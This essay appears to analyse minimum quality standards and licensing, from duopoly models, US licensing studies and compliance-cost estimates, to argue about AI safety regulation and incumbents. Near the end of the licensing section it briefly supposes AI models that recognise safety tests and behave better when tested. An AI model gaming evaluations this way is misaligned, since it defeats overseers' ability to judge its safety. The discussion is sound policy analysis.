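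The floor raises the price of the weaker, cheaper product from 0.010 to 0.012, but its quality rises proportionally more. The price per unit of quality therefore falls from 0.213 to 0.203, and a few people who bought nothing before now buy. Ronnen finds that every buyer gains, including those who would have bought something above the floor anyway.

Total development spending rises too. If quality means technical progress, a floor of 0.06 produces slightly more innovation, and a floor of 0.095 raises development spending by 18 percent. At 0.095, the firm with the weaker product spends almost four times as much on development as it did without a floor, while the firm with the better product spends about 8 percent more.

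### The floor that empties the market

With a quality floor of 0.095, the weaker firm barely breaks even. Above about 0.096, its revenue no longer covers its development cost. At 0.10, it would earn 0.0047 from a product that cost 0.0050 to develop, so it leaves the market.

The surviving firm is now a monopolist. At quality s, it charges s/2, sells to half the potential buyers and earns s/4 − s²/2, which is highest when s is 0.25. It therefore offers slightly lower quality than the better firm did before the floor, at a higher price. More than a quarter of all potential buyers bought the product before the floor but now go without it. Buyers' gain is 28 percent below its level without a floor, compared with 34 percent above that level when the floor was only a twentieth lower.

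A regulator could easily miss the damage, because it would appear only in prices and the number of customers. The surviving firm comfortably exceeds the floor, and the average quality of the products sold rises from 0.185 to 0.250 because the cheap product has disappeared. Judged by compliance and average quality, the rule would seem to have worked.

The monopolist also earns almost twice what the better firm earned at a floor of 0.095. A firm might therefore choose its quality to push a struggling rival out. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) shows that a floor can make this possible.

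Rouviere and Soubeyran point out that Ronnen's analysis leaves out entry and exit, as Ronnen acknowledged. This omission is serious for anyone setting a real floor, because buyers in the example do best at a floor just below the point where the weaker firm leaves. A regulator would have to know both firms' costs to find that floor. If it didn't know them, it would be wise to stay well below its best guess, since a floor slightly too high would hurt buyers far more than one slightly too low.

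### Costs that rise with every sale

The model assumes that a firm pays for quality once, in development. That suits software better than cars, where an extra airbag adds to the cost of every vehicle. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) studies firms whose cost per unit rises with quality. A mild floor still raises the quality of both firms' products. But when the better firm improves its product in response, its unit cost rises too, and some of its customers may pay for quality they don't much want. All buyers gain only if the floor narrows the quality gap between the firms enough. Otherwise, only the weaker firm's customers benefit.

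The cheaper firm can also dominate such a market. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) finds that this happens when buyers care much more about having the product at all than about its quality. As this preference grows, the cheaper firm takes first the larger share of sales and then the larger profit. Whether a floor raises total welfare then depends on these preferences.

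### Firms that compete in quantities

The firms in Ronnen's model compete by setting prices. In some industries, firms instead decide how much to produce and sell it at whatever price buyers will pay. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changes only this assumption and finds that a mild floor always lowers total welfare, the combined gain of buyers and firms.

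This is because firms that compete in quantities have less to fear from similar rivals. In *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) calculate the unregulated qualities with the same costs and buyers as in the example above. The better product has a quality of 0.252, almost the same as under price competition, but the weaker one reaches 0.090 rather than 0.048. A floor therefore has much less to correct than under price competition, which made the weaker firm keep its quality artificially low. The weaker firm also survives a floor of 0.10, with a profit of about 0.0027, whereas the same floor would drive it out under price competition.

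Lambertini and Tampieri then add pollution that harms outsiders and grows with total output. Once pollution does enough damage, a floor is worthwhile again. In their numerical example, the regulator's preferred floor raises the weaker product's quality from 0.090 to 0.099. Buyers gain 0.0009 and firms lose 0.0013, so the floor would be a net loss if only they counted. But output also falls slightly, which reduces the harm to outsiders by 0.0004, just enough to leave society better off.

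The floor comes out only slightly ahead. Better products in this model are no cleaner, so the floor helps outsiders only by reducing the number of people who buy. A floor on safety itself could help outsiders more directly by making each product less dangerous, so the case for it could be much stronger than the case for the quality floor in this model.

### A third firm, and inventions that may fail

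Ronnen's result also depends on the number of firms. Carlo Scarpa added a third firm in 1998 and, according to Chen and Serfes, found that a floor can lower the quality of the best product. With two firms, the leader responds to a rival's improvement by raising its own quality, but when there are three, some may respond by lowering theirs. The type of competition also matters. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) finds that a floor raises average quality when three firms compete in quantities, although total welfare still falls if all three are domestic.

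The assumption that firms get the quality they pay for may matter more for innovation than any of these, because real research often fails. *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (McCannon, 2018) models entrepreneurs who can't be sure what quality their investment will produce. In this model, a floor still raises the expected quality of the weaker product, but under reasonable conditions it lowers the expected quality of the better one, and average quality can fall.

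The two-firm example suggests one way this could happen. Without a floor, the better firm earns 0.0229 more than the weaker one. With a floor of 0.095, the difference falls to 0.0161 because the firms compete harder. An entrepreneur deciding whether to gamble on becoming the leader therefore has about 30 percent less to gain.

A floor can also discourage projects that might have produced excellent products, which would have met it, by removing the revenue from a mediocre result. Suppose a project costs $12 million and has an even chance of producing an excellent product that earns $20 million or a mediocre one that earns $6 million. The expected profit is $1 million, so the project goes ahead. If a floor bars the mediocre product, the project has an expected loss of $2 million and the entrepreneur drops it.

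This makes it hard to say whether a floor generally increases or reduces innovation. In Ronnen's model, a mild floor leads both firms to spend more on development. In McCannon's, the same kind of rule can discourage the attempt that would have produced the best product. Ronnen's model seems to be the better guide to improvements that firms can reliably make by spending more, such as stronger brakes, while McCannon's seems better suited to research with unpredictable outcomes.

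### A regulator that measures badly

Chen and Serfes drop the earlier assumption that every firm that stays in the market obeys the floor, because it is often false. Three years after California set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, for example, a third of the homes still fell short.

In their model, an inspector measures each firm's quality with some random error and fines it in proportion to any apparent shortfall. Buyers see quality accurately, but the regulator needs evidence it can defend. A firm far below the floor expects a fine whatever it does, and a small improvement hardly changes its chance of failing. The firm closest to the floor has the strongest reason to improve, because a little more quality makes a false or narrow failure much less likely.

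When the floor is low, that is the weaker firm, and raising the floor narrows the gap between the products, as in Ronnen's model. But when the floor is high, it can be the better firm, and raising the floor then widens the gap. This weakens price competition and makes both products more expensive for their quality. Some buyers are worse off and some stop buying, even though neither firm leaves the market.

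In their numerical example, the effects are tiny. Raising the floor from 0.22 to 0.23 increases the ratio between the two firms' qualities by less than 0.01 percent. The fines are also so low that the weaker firm mostly ignores the floor and keeps its quality near 0.05, about a quarter of the required level. Raising the fine by 5 percent narrows the quality gap again, so a government that finds widespread violations may do better to increase the penalty than to tighten the standard.

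More accurate inspection may lower the quality of the safest products while raising that of the worst. Firms that already comply keep a margin above the floor in case the inspector makes a mistake, and they can safely trim it if measurements improve. That isn't necessarily bad, since the margin costs money.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

Developing an AI model is mostly a fixed cost, because a company pays to train it once, however many people use it. The same is true of much safety work, such as searching for dangerous abilities before release. Ronnen's version therefore fits AI better than Crampes and Hollander's. The fit isn't perfect, because every answer uses computing power, and larger models generally use more. A safety filter that runs on every answer adds to the cost of each one, and the same filter would take a much larger share of a cheap model's price than of an expensive one's.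 In the two-firm example, a filter costing 0.005 per sale would equal half the weaker product's price but less than a twentieth of the better one's.

Whether AI companies compete on price or quantity is harder to judge. They post prices and change them often, which looks like price competition. But they also have to secure chips and data centres in advance, and firms that commit to capacity before setting prices can end up behaving as though they competed on quantity. If computing power stays scarce, Valletti's result may be more relevant, and a floor would be justified only if it prevented some harm to third parties.

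Ronnen argues that such benefits to others strengthen the case for a floor, and gives safety products as an example. This is right but incomplete, because the better firm improves when its rival does only if buyers pay for quality, as the model assumes. Buyers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only outsiders, so the better firm has little commercial reason to exceed a floor on those safeguards.

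A requirement of this kind works more like a fixed fee for being in the market. Suppose each firm in the example must pay for a safety test that its buyers don't value. If the test costs less than 0.0015, both firms stay and neither changes its price or quality, because a fixed cost doesn't affect which price or quality earns the most. If it costs more, the weaker firm leaves and the price of the better product jumps to 0.125.

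The leader could have paid sixteen times as much and still broken even. It gains from any test that costs between 0.0015 and about 0.0068, because the profit from monopoly more than covers the cost. That gives a leader a reason to support a rule it would otherwise oppose. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell) shows that a leader can also induce a weaker standard by committing to its quality before the regulator acts.

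A test that drives a firm out of the market can still benefit society if it prevents enough harm to outsiders. In the example, losing the weaker firm costs buyers and firms together about a tenth of what the market was worth to them, plus what the survivor pays for the test. The test would have to prevent more harm than that. This might be easy where there is a risk of catastrophe, provided that the test really reduces the risk. A test that models can detect and pass without being safe would impose the same costs and bring few of the benefits.

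As the market grows, the weaker firm can also bear a higher testing cost before it exits. If the number of buyers in the example doubled, each firm would choose to double its quality, and the weaker firm's profit would quadruple to about 0.006. It could then afford a test four times as expensive. Rapid growth in demand for AI may therefore let smaller developers survive rules that would have forced them out a few years earlier, unless the cost of testing grows as fast.

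## What happened when governments licensed services and set quality floors?

Quality floors have usually reduced the number of sellers and raised prices, but their effect on quality varies much more. Tougher rules for plumbers and painters brought no improvement that customers noticed, while early licensing of midwives reduced deaths in childbirth. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where states often regulate the same job differently, so economists can compare the results.

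### Fewer sellers

Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, followed individual child-care centres and local markets as states changed their rules. They adjusted for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected every state at once. Tighter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, but raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones.

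A likely explanation is that parents in rich areas can pay what a better centre costs, so centres there improve and stay open, while centres close where parents can't pay. The effect of the same rule would then vary from town to town with what parents can pay. The main doubt is whether states changed their rules because their child-care markets were already changing. If they did, the study would attribute some of that change to the rules.

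Licensing restricts entry more directly, and about one in five working Americans holds a licence. The rules vary by state. Dental assistants need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin, and opticians need one in Texas but not in Louisiana. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used hundreds of such differences in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. With data from a large government household survey, they compared each occupation's employment across states where different shares of its workers hold licences, adjusting for the occupation's national size and the size of each state's workforce. They estimate that moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed cuts its employment by 29 percent.

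That figure is the least reliable in their study. When they compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall shrank to about 8 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The job losses fell mainly on people who change occupations often. Employment dropped by about half among the quarter of workers most likely to switch, and did not drop at all among the half least likely to. By the study's estimate, a licence takes about 1.4 years of training on average. This is in effect a fixed compliance cost, so it is a much greater burden on someone who works in the occupation for three years than on someone who stays for thirty.

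Small meat plants had the same problem. In 1993, contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain killed four people and made about 700 ill, according to the trade magazine Meat+Poultry. The outbreak led to the 1996 hazard-control rule for meat plants. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which enforces the rule, gave smaller plants more time to comply. Plants with 500 or more workers had until January 1998, those with 10 to 499 had until January 1999, and the smallest had about a year more (FSIS, 1996).

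Some small plants closed despite the extra time. In *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002) estimated each plant's chance of closing from features of the plant, its owner and its region. In a follow-up on whether the rule caused closures, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) extended the comparison to the years before and after it came in. They found that small and very small slaughter plants were more likely to close while the rule was being phased in than before. But the rule covered every plant, so there was no unregulated group to compare them with, and anything else that hurt small plants in those years would look like an effect of the rule.

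### Higher prices

In the two-firm example, a mild floor made the better product cheaper. In *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, Panzar and Savage (2011) show that this need not happen when sellers sometimes cheat. When its costs suddenly rise, a restaurant with a good reputation may serve worse food at the old price until customers notice. A floor makes a good reputation cheaper to build, because a new restaurant can charge more before it has one. But a floor also limits how much an established restaurant can save by cheating in a bad year, so its normal prices have to cover more. Either effect can be larger, and Panzar and Savage conclude that the net effect on price can only be determined from data.

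Prices mostly rise with licensing. Kleiner and Soltas find that it raises wages by 15 percent. If employers pass the full increase on to customers, a $100 job costs about $115. Customers also value the work roughly $12 more, leaving them about $3 worse off, a loss too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

Licensing reduces the value that customers and workers get from the occupation by about 12 percent. Workers bear about 70 percent of that loss, since their higher wages cover only about 60 percent of what the training costs them. Workers often campaign for licences anyway, and Kleiner and Soltas suggest a possible reason: new licensing laws may exempt people already in the job, who would get the higher wage without paying for the training.

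*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) measured what customers paid on an online marketplace for home repairs, where customers post a job and plumbers, painters and other professionals reply with quotes. The study scored how hard each state makes it to enter each of 18 occupations. Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who must pass two exams and pay $206, are about average. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, who need five years' experience, are one standard deviation stricter.

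A difference of that size was associated with 2.2 percent fewer quotes per job and 3.2 percent higher prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were over 20 percent higher. The researchers knew the details of each request, including the size of the house, so they could rule out bigger jobs in strict states as the explanation, but not every other difference between states.

### Did quality improve?

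Stricter licensing did not lead to more five-star reviews on the platform or make customers more likely to come back. Farronato and colleagues also tested whether customers care about licences. When a professional uploads proof of a licence, the platform checks it and then awards a badge, typically six days later. The delay doesn't depend on who the professional is, so the researchers could compare the same person's success just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no significant difference to the chance of being hired, but that chance increased sharply after a first review.

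A separate survey of people who had recently paid for home repairs suggests that most know little about licences when they choose someone, which makes it less likely that customers ignore the badge because they assume everyone has a licence. Only 61 percent were sure that the person they hired had one, and most of those found out only when they signed the contract. Fewer than 1 percent named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues add some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. If so, a licence should matter more where there are no reviews.

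Averages can also hide how a quality floor affects the worst sellers, the group it targets. In the 1990s and 2000s, some American states raised teacher licensing requirements to keep out weak candidates, while others lowered them to attract strong candidates who had better-paid options. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) shows that both policies had some logic. Extra requirements can deter a weak student who would struggle to meet them and also an excellent one who could earn more as an engineer. Losing both would leave the average unchanged.

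One study scored states' teacher-licensing rules on 37 requirements between 1991 and 2007 and matched the scores to a survey of 26,280 teachers. It measured teacher quality by the average admission-test score at the college each teacher had attended. When a state's rules became one standard deviation stricter, quality at the 10th percentile of secondary-school teachers, near the bottom of the range, rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Average quality and quality at the top did not change significantly, and there were no significant changes among elementary-school teachers. Poor districts did not clearly lose good teachers, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

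On paper, the floor did roughly what it should. But the measure was the selectivity of the colleges teachers attended, and a graduate of a selective college may still teach badly. Larsen and colleagues cite less encouraging earlier research on pupils' test scores. One study found lower scores in states that required a master's degree, and another found no significant link between scores and certification exams.

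Customers' valuations suggest that states have broadly licensed the right jobs. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a licence would add nothing to what customers will pay in occupations that no state licenses, but adds about 50 percent in those that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. They conclude that licensing probably does more good than harm in the occupations that every state licenses. They extrapolated both figures from occupations that only some states license, because an occupation licensed everywhere or nowhere allows no direct comparison between states.

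### Harm too rare for a review

A customer can tell whether a roofer was late, but may not learn for years that the roofer ignored basic safety measures. Farronato and colleagues warn that their data could miss extremely rare but costly mistakes, and their figures show that this could easily happen.

Suppose that one electrical job in 20,000 starts a fire that does $400,000 of damage, and that stricter licensing halves the risk. That saves an average of $10 per job. The average job on the platform cost $239, so a 3.2 percent price increase adds about $8, which is less than the stricter rule saves. But the analysis of customer satisfaction covered about 120,000 completed jobs. If all of them carried this risk, the stricter rule would reduce the expected number of fires from about six to three, and three fewer bad reviews would not visibly change the average rating.

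Testing whether quality floors prevent rare harms therefore requires records of those harms. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used records of maternal deaths. American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold licences at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the study could compare places with a licensing law to places that did not yet have one. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent and may have slightly reduced infant deaths. An earlier draft put the reduction in maternal deaths at 6 to 7 percent. Anderson and colleagues call the result the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health.

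Few families could have noticed a 7.5 percent drop in mothers' deaths. If 7 mothers died in every 1,000 births, a drop of that size would save about one life in every 1,900 births. A midwife who attended 100 births a year would see one fewer death in 19 years. The study's main weakness is that medicine and public health changed a great deal in those decades. If places that licensed midwives also improved their hospitals or sanitation at the same time, those improvements would explain part of the drop.

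Early midwife licensing laws restricted who could practise, but modern ones have given families more choice of provider. Kiser (2024) studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began licensing midwives who are not nurses, with little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. A licence can widen a market if the alternative is a ban or legal uncertainty.

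### Why the results differ

Whether licensing helps depends partly on how well buyers can judge quality themselves. Someone who hires a painter can read reviews beforehand and inspect the wall afterwards, so a licence adds little. A pregnant woman in 1910 had no such way to judge a midwife's skill, and a mistake could kill her. This fits Leland's argument that quality floors help most when buyers care a lot about quality they can't observe.

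The effect of a rule also depends on what it checks. Most licences require training, fees and exams but don't check the finished work, so they help only if those requirements predict good work. In Larsen and colleagues' study, required academic courses accounted for the improvement among the weakest teachers, while teacher tests, training in teaching methods and background checks had no robust effect. The meat rule also covered results. FSIS said that plants had to combine hazard controls with objective checks on the result, and it made slaughter plants test for *E. coli*, which could reveal contamination even when a plant's plan looked sound. However, the studies of plant closures count plants rather than illnesses, so they can't show whether the meat became safer.

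The effect of a standard may also depend on who writes it. Leland expected a profession that sets its own standard to set it too high, and two cases give some reason to suspect this. North Carolina's dental board, on which practising dentists held most of the seats, told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, and federal antitrust officials took it to court. For teachers, the requirements that seemed to work were academic courses, which many teacher-training programmes had opposed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because none of these studies compares the same rule written by insiders and by outsiders.

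### From plumbers to AI models

These studies measure sellers, prices and quality, not invention. They can help predict who would stay in a regulated AI market and whether its products would be safer, but they are a poor guide to how fast the technology would advance. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate of an overall loss applies especially poorly to AI because it leaves out harm to third parties. Their result would reverse only if each year of required training were worth about 9 percent to third parties, more than the 6 percent it is worth to customers. They find that implausible for jobs that only some states license, such as dental assistant. But harm to third parties is the main reason to regulate an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid.

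Customer reviews would not help identify dangerous AI models, although they seem to serve much of the purpose of a licence in home repairs. A criminal who gets good instructions from a model has no reason to complain, and the victims cannot review a product they never used. Even an ordinary user who has asked a model ten thousand harmless questions has learned almost nothing about how it would answer a dangerous one.

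Testing is where AI might do better than the professions. A licensing board examines the midwife, because it can't watch her deliver thousands of babies before deciding whether to let her practise. An AI developer or a regulator can run the model itself thousands of times before release. If a model fails with probability f on each independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is

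1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Running 30,000 trials gives a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 trials. A test like that screens the product, whereas most licences screen inputs, as does a rule that a developer must have a safety plan or qualified staff.

The calculation holds only if the test resembles real use. If a failure occurs once in a billion uses, testers would need three billion trials to find it with the same confidence, unless they know where to look. And if a model recognises the test and behaves better, more trials of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

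## Do safety rules protect incumbents?

A safety rule can protect incumbents even when it costs them money, because it may cost their rivals more. American drug regulation seems to have worked this way, hurting small firms' research while the largest firms gained. The AI laws now in force are less likely to protect incumbents, since their main duties fall on developers with large revenues.

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so it would pay about 0.03 percent of that one quarter's revenue. A developer with $10 million in yearly revenue would pay half of it. Some firms of that size would close and others would never start. If Anthropic then earned more than $5 million a year in extra profit from customers those firms would have served, it would be better off with the rule and have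 a reason to lobby for it.

Waiting for approval also favors large companies. A start-up with $6 million that spends $1 million a month runs out of money if approval takes seven months, while a large company can fund itself from the products it already sells.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* credits the first formal model of it to Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Salop and Scheffman consider the strategy more credible than selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, because the leading firm gives up no short-run profit and can gain even if the competitor survives. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

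Their model has one large firm, which sets the price, and many small ones, which produce until the cost of one more unit equals that price. Suppose a rule raises this cost by C for the small firms. They produce less, and if the large firm keeps its own output the same, the price rises by

C / [1 + b/((1 − m)·k)].

Here m is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers purchase b percent less and small firms supply k percent more. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

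Suppose a large firm has 60 percent of the market, the elasticity of demand (b) is 1, and the elasticity of the small firms' supply (k) is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $4. If the rule costs the large firm $3 per unit, it gains $1 per unit. But if buyers are more sensitive to price, with b at 2.8, the price rises by only $2 and the large firm loses $1 per unit.

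A one-off safety test doesn't raise the cost of each unit, so it helps the large firm only by driving competitors out of the market or keeping them out. A mild minimum quality standard can even reduce the leader's profit, as it does in Ronnen's model.

### Do industries write their own rules?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then mainly benefits the industry. He reasoned that an industry with political power would want rules rather than cash because new firms would enter to share the cash, whereas rules can keep them out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

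This idea is now called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

Stigler's best example is the weight limits American states had imposed on trucks by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete, and where roads were better. The first two patterns reflect the interests of farmers and railways. But a regulator who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones, so the example supports a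 weaker claim than Stigler's.

A ProMarket critique published on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version of the argument by the economist Sam Peltzman. Rules that improve health or safety on balance can still reduce competition, as when the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law led many smaller banks to exit.

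Politics doesn't always favour the biggest firms. Stigler himself observed that small firms have more influence over a political decision than over a market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas worth 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest 3.8 percent. AI laws also contain exemptions for small developers, which is consistent with Stigler's observation.

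### What AI rules cost

The $5 million above is only an illustration, and published estimates for AI rules are much lower. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two for the EU AI Act. Koh and colleagues (2024) put the cost for some types of AI system at up to €400,000, and Laurer and colleagues (2021) put it at up to 17 percent of a system's total cost.

Before New York amended its RAISE Act, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, estimated that complying would take a frontier developer between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). AEI got these figures by asking language models to read the law, and its *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable".

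*SCITUS* (2026) collected figures from 15 Canadian organisations, ten of them in the public sector, that have to comply with several sets of AI rules. Those without enough in-house expertise paid outsiders $45,000 to $75,000 per system. An organisation with ten or more systems could spend over $500,000 a year if it handled each jurisdiction separately, although 60 to 70 percent of the paperwork overlapped.

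| Estimate | Made by | Covers | Share of $10 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Illustration | One year under an imagined rule | 50% |
| Up to €400,000 | Koh and colleagues | One AI system under the EU Act | 4–5% |
| $214,000–$562,000 | AEI, at an assumed $200 an hour | First year under the original RAISE Act | 2–6% |
| $45,000–$75,000 | *SCITUS* | Outside experts for one system | 0.5–0.8% |

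A cost of 5 percent of revenue would strain a small firm but rarely close it. However, these estimates mostly cover assessment and paperwork. They leave out the costs of waiting for approval and of making a model safe enough to pass a government standard, which could be much larger.

Laurer and colleagues' percentage also implies a very different burden from a fixed sum. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17 percent would be $170 million, while €400,000 would be about 0.05 percent. If compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, large firms have no built-in advantage. They may still find it easier than small ones to avoid the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high costs tempt firms to circumvent the EU AI Act, while heavy fines push them to obey its letter. Finding a lawful way around a rule takes lawyers, and large companies already employ them.

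### Does regulation cost small firms more?

The strongest evidence that regulation can help large firms comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) studied how US Food and Drug Administration rules affected companies with research budgets of different sizes. He used trends in the United Kingdom as a control because research productivity could have fallen for other reasons, such as a shortage of good ideas.

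Thomas found "devastating reductions" in research productivity at smaller American companies. The largest suffered only moderate declines, and weaker competition apparently raised their sales by more than enough to compensate. This is the pattern Salop and Scheffman describe, though it doesn't show that the large companies sought the rules. The finding depends on Britain being a good guide to what would have happened in America without the rules.

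A broader study, Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that medium-sized firms bear the heaviest burden. It used data on workers' occupations and tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. That share was about 47 percent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that it was also 18 percent higher than at large firms, which implies that the share at large firms was about 25 percent higher than at the smallest.

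Fixed costs can explain why the share falls as a medium-sized firm grows large, but not why it rises as a small firm grows. The Regulatory Review lists two possible causes of the rise: many rules apply only to firms above a certain size, and governments may enforce them unevenly.

The figures probably understate the burden on small firms. In a research brief with the same title, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic say their measure doesn't separately capture the fixed costs of setting up a compliance system, such as learning the rules. It also omits payments to outside lawyers and accountants, although in industry surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. And because the measure is based on wage bills, it misses firms that regulation kept from starting.

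### Mattel's laboratories

In 2007, several dozen companies recalled toys contaminated with lead. Six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys, involved Mattel, the largest toy maker in the United States. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that set strict limits on lead and required makers of children's products to have independent laboratories test them.

Mattel had pushed hard for an exception in the law that let a company use its own laboratory if it protected the staff from pressure to alter results, Claims Journal (2009) reported. Mattel spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008. The following summer, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) approved the first seven laboratories under the exception, all owned by Mattel. Critics said this gave Mattel an advantage over smaller companies, which had to pay outsiders several hundred to many thousands of dollars per test.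 Mattel replied that its experts worked beside the production lines and could test more than any other toy company.

By law, the CPSC could approve Mattel's laboratories only if it found that each would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) contains the staff's explanation of this standard and their recommendation to the commissioners, in which they advised against two of the permissions that the laboratories had requested. In 2010, the CPSC approved two more Mattel laboratories and one each from two other companies, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Nine of the eleven laboratories in the two votes belonged to Mattel.

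Stigler's theory doesn't explain this law very well, because Congress acted after the recalls frightened parents. Mattel's influence shows in the exception, which let the company comply using laboratories it already owned. An AI law with a similar exception would let developers with large safety teams certify their own models while everyone else had to hire an auditor.

The testing requirement was a heavy financial burden on small toy makers. CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, which its staff completed in 2021, treats a cost above 1 percent of revenue as potentially significant. A maker of $25 toys would have to sell 8,000 of a design each year to keep a $2,000 annual test within that threshold. One importer faced a $2,350 bill to test a handmade German doll and said that importing it was no longer viable.

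The CPSC reduced these costs by letting companies test a component once and use the result for every product that contains it. A maker of about 1,000 wooden toys and gifts told the agency that this had cut its bill from an estimated $1 million per round of testing to about $50,000. The firm still dropped many unusual designs that sold in small numbers, "not for safety reasons but for testing costs". Most of its new products are now additions to existing ones, because they can share the same tests. The rule therefore redirected the firm's innovation, though not towards greater safety.

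Very small manufacturers can avoid some of the outside testing, and about 2,300 had registered to do so in 2019. But many firms that the government otherwise classes as small earn too much to qualify, and even the smallest must use outside laboratories to test for certain hazards, such as small parts that could choke a child.

### Can a rule spare small developers?

AI laws already exempt small developers from most duties. The firm with $10 million in revenue is far below the RAISE Act's $500 million threshold, so it would avoid most of the cost that AEI estimated. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* notes that it also would not face the fines for breaking the heavier duties. For a developer just above the threshold, AEI's highest cost estimate is about 0.1 percent of revenue.

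The drawback is that a small developer can still build a dangerous model, and its limited assets weaken the deterrent effect of liability.

A regulator could instead make the cost depend on the model's risk. Suppose every developer runs a $20,000 screening test, and only the one model in fifty that shows a worrying ability needs the full $5 million assessment. The average cost is then $120,000 per model. A small developer whose model fails the screening may still be unable to pay for the full assessment, but the rule then excludes a risky model, not just a small firm.

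If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested every developer's models at public expense, a small developer would no longer need to find $5 million, but it would still have to wait for the result.

Supporters of regulation also point out that training costs already keep most firms out of frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates that OpenAI spent $2.1 million training GPT-3 and $41 million training GPT-4, and a prediction that frontier models would cost about $1 billion to train in 2024. Adding $5 million for compliance would more than triple the cost of GPT-3, but would raise the cost of GPT-4 by 12 percent and that of a $1 billion model by 0.5 percent. This is a good argument for rules that cover only frontier models, but it doesn't hold for a company that adapts an existing open model for $200,000, as many new firms are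 likely to do when they start.

### Who wants what in AI?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities and to let outside evaluators work inside them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, 2026). David Sacks, who opposes an approval regime, accused the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

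The suspicion that safety rules protect incumbents is reasonable, since an agreement among leading firms to slow down would reduce competition between them whatever their motives. Whether it would protect their lead depends on its terms. If every developer had to limit how fast its models improved, the ranking would stay roughly the same, but a cap on model capability would hold back the leader first and let the others catch up.

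Much of the large companies' record looks more like a preference for rules they can accept than an attempt to burden start-ups. OpenAI went from favouring licences to opposing routine government clearance, yet it has endorsed the state laws, which mostly burden companies of its size. Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators, which would place some burden on it, but White reports that it declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Hashim judged Anthropic's draft federal bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

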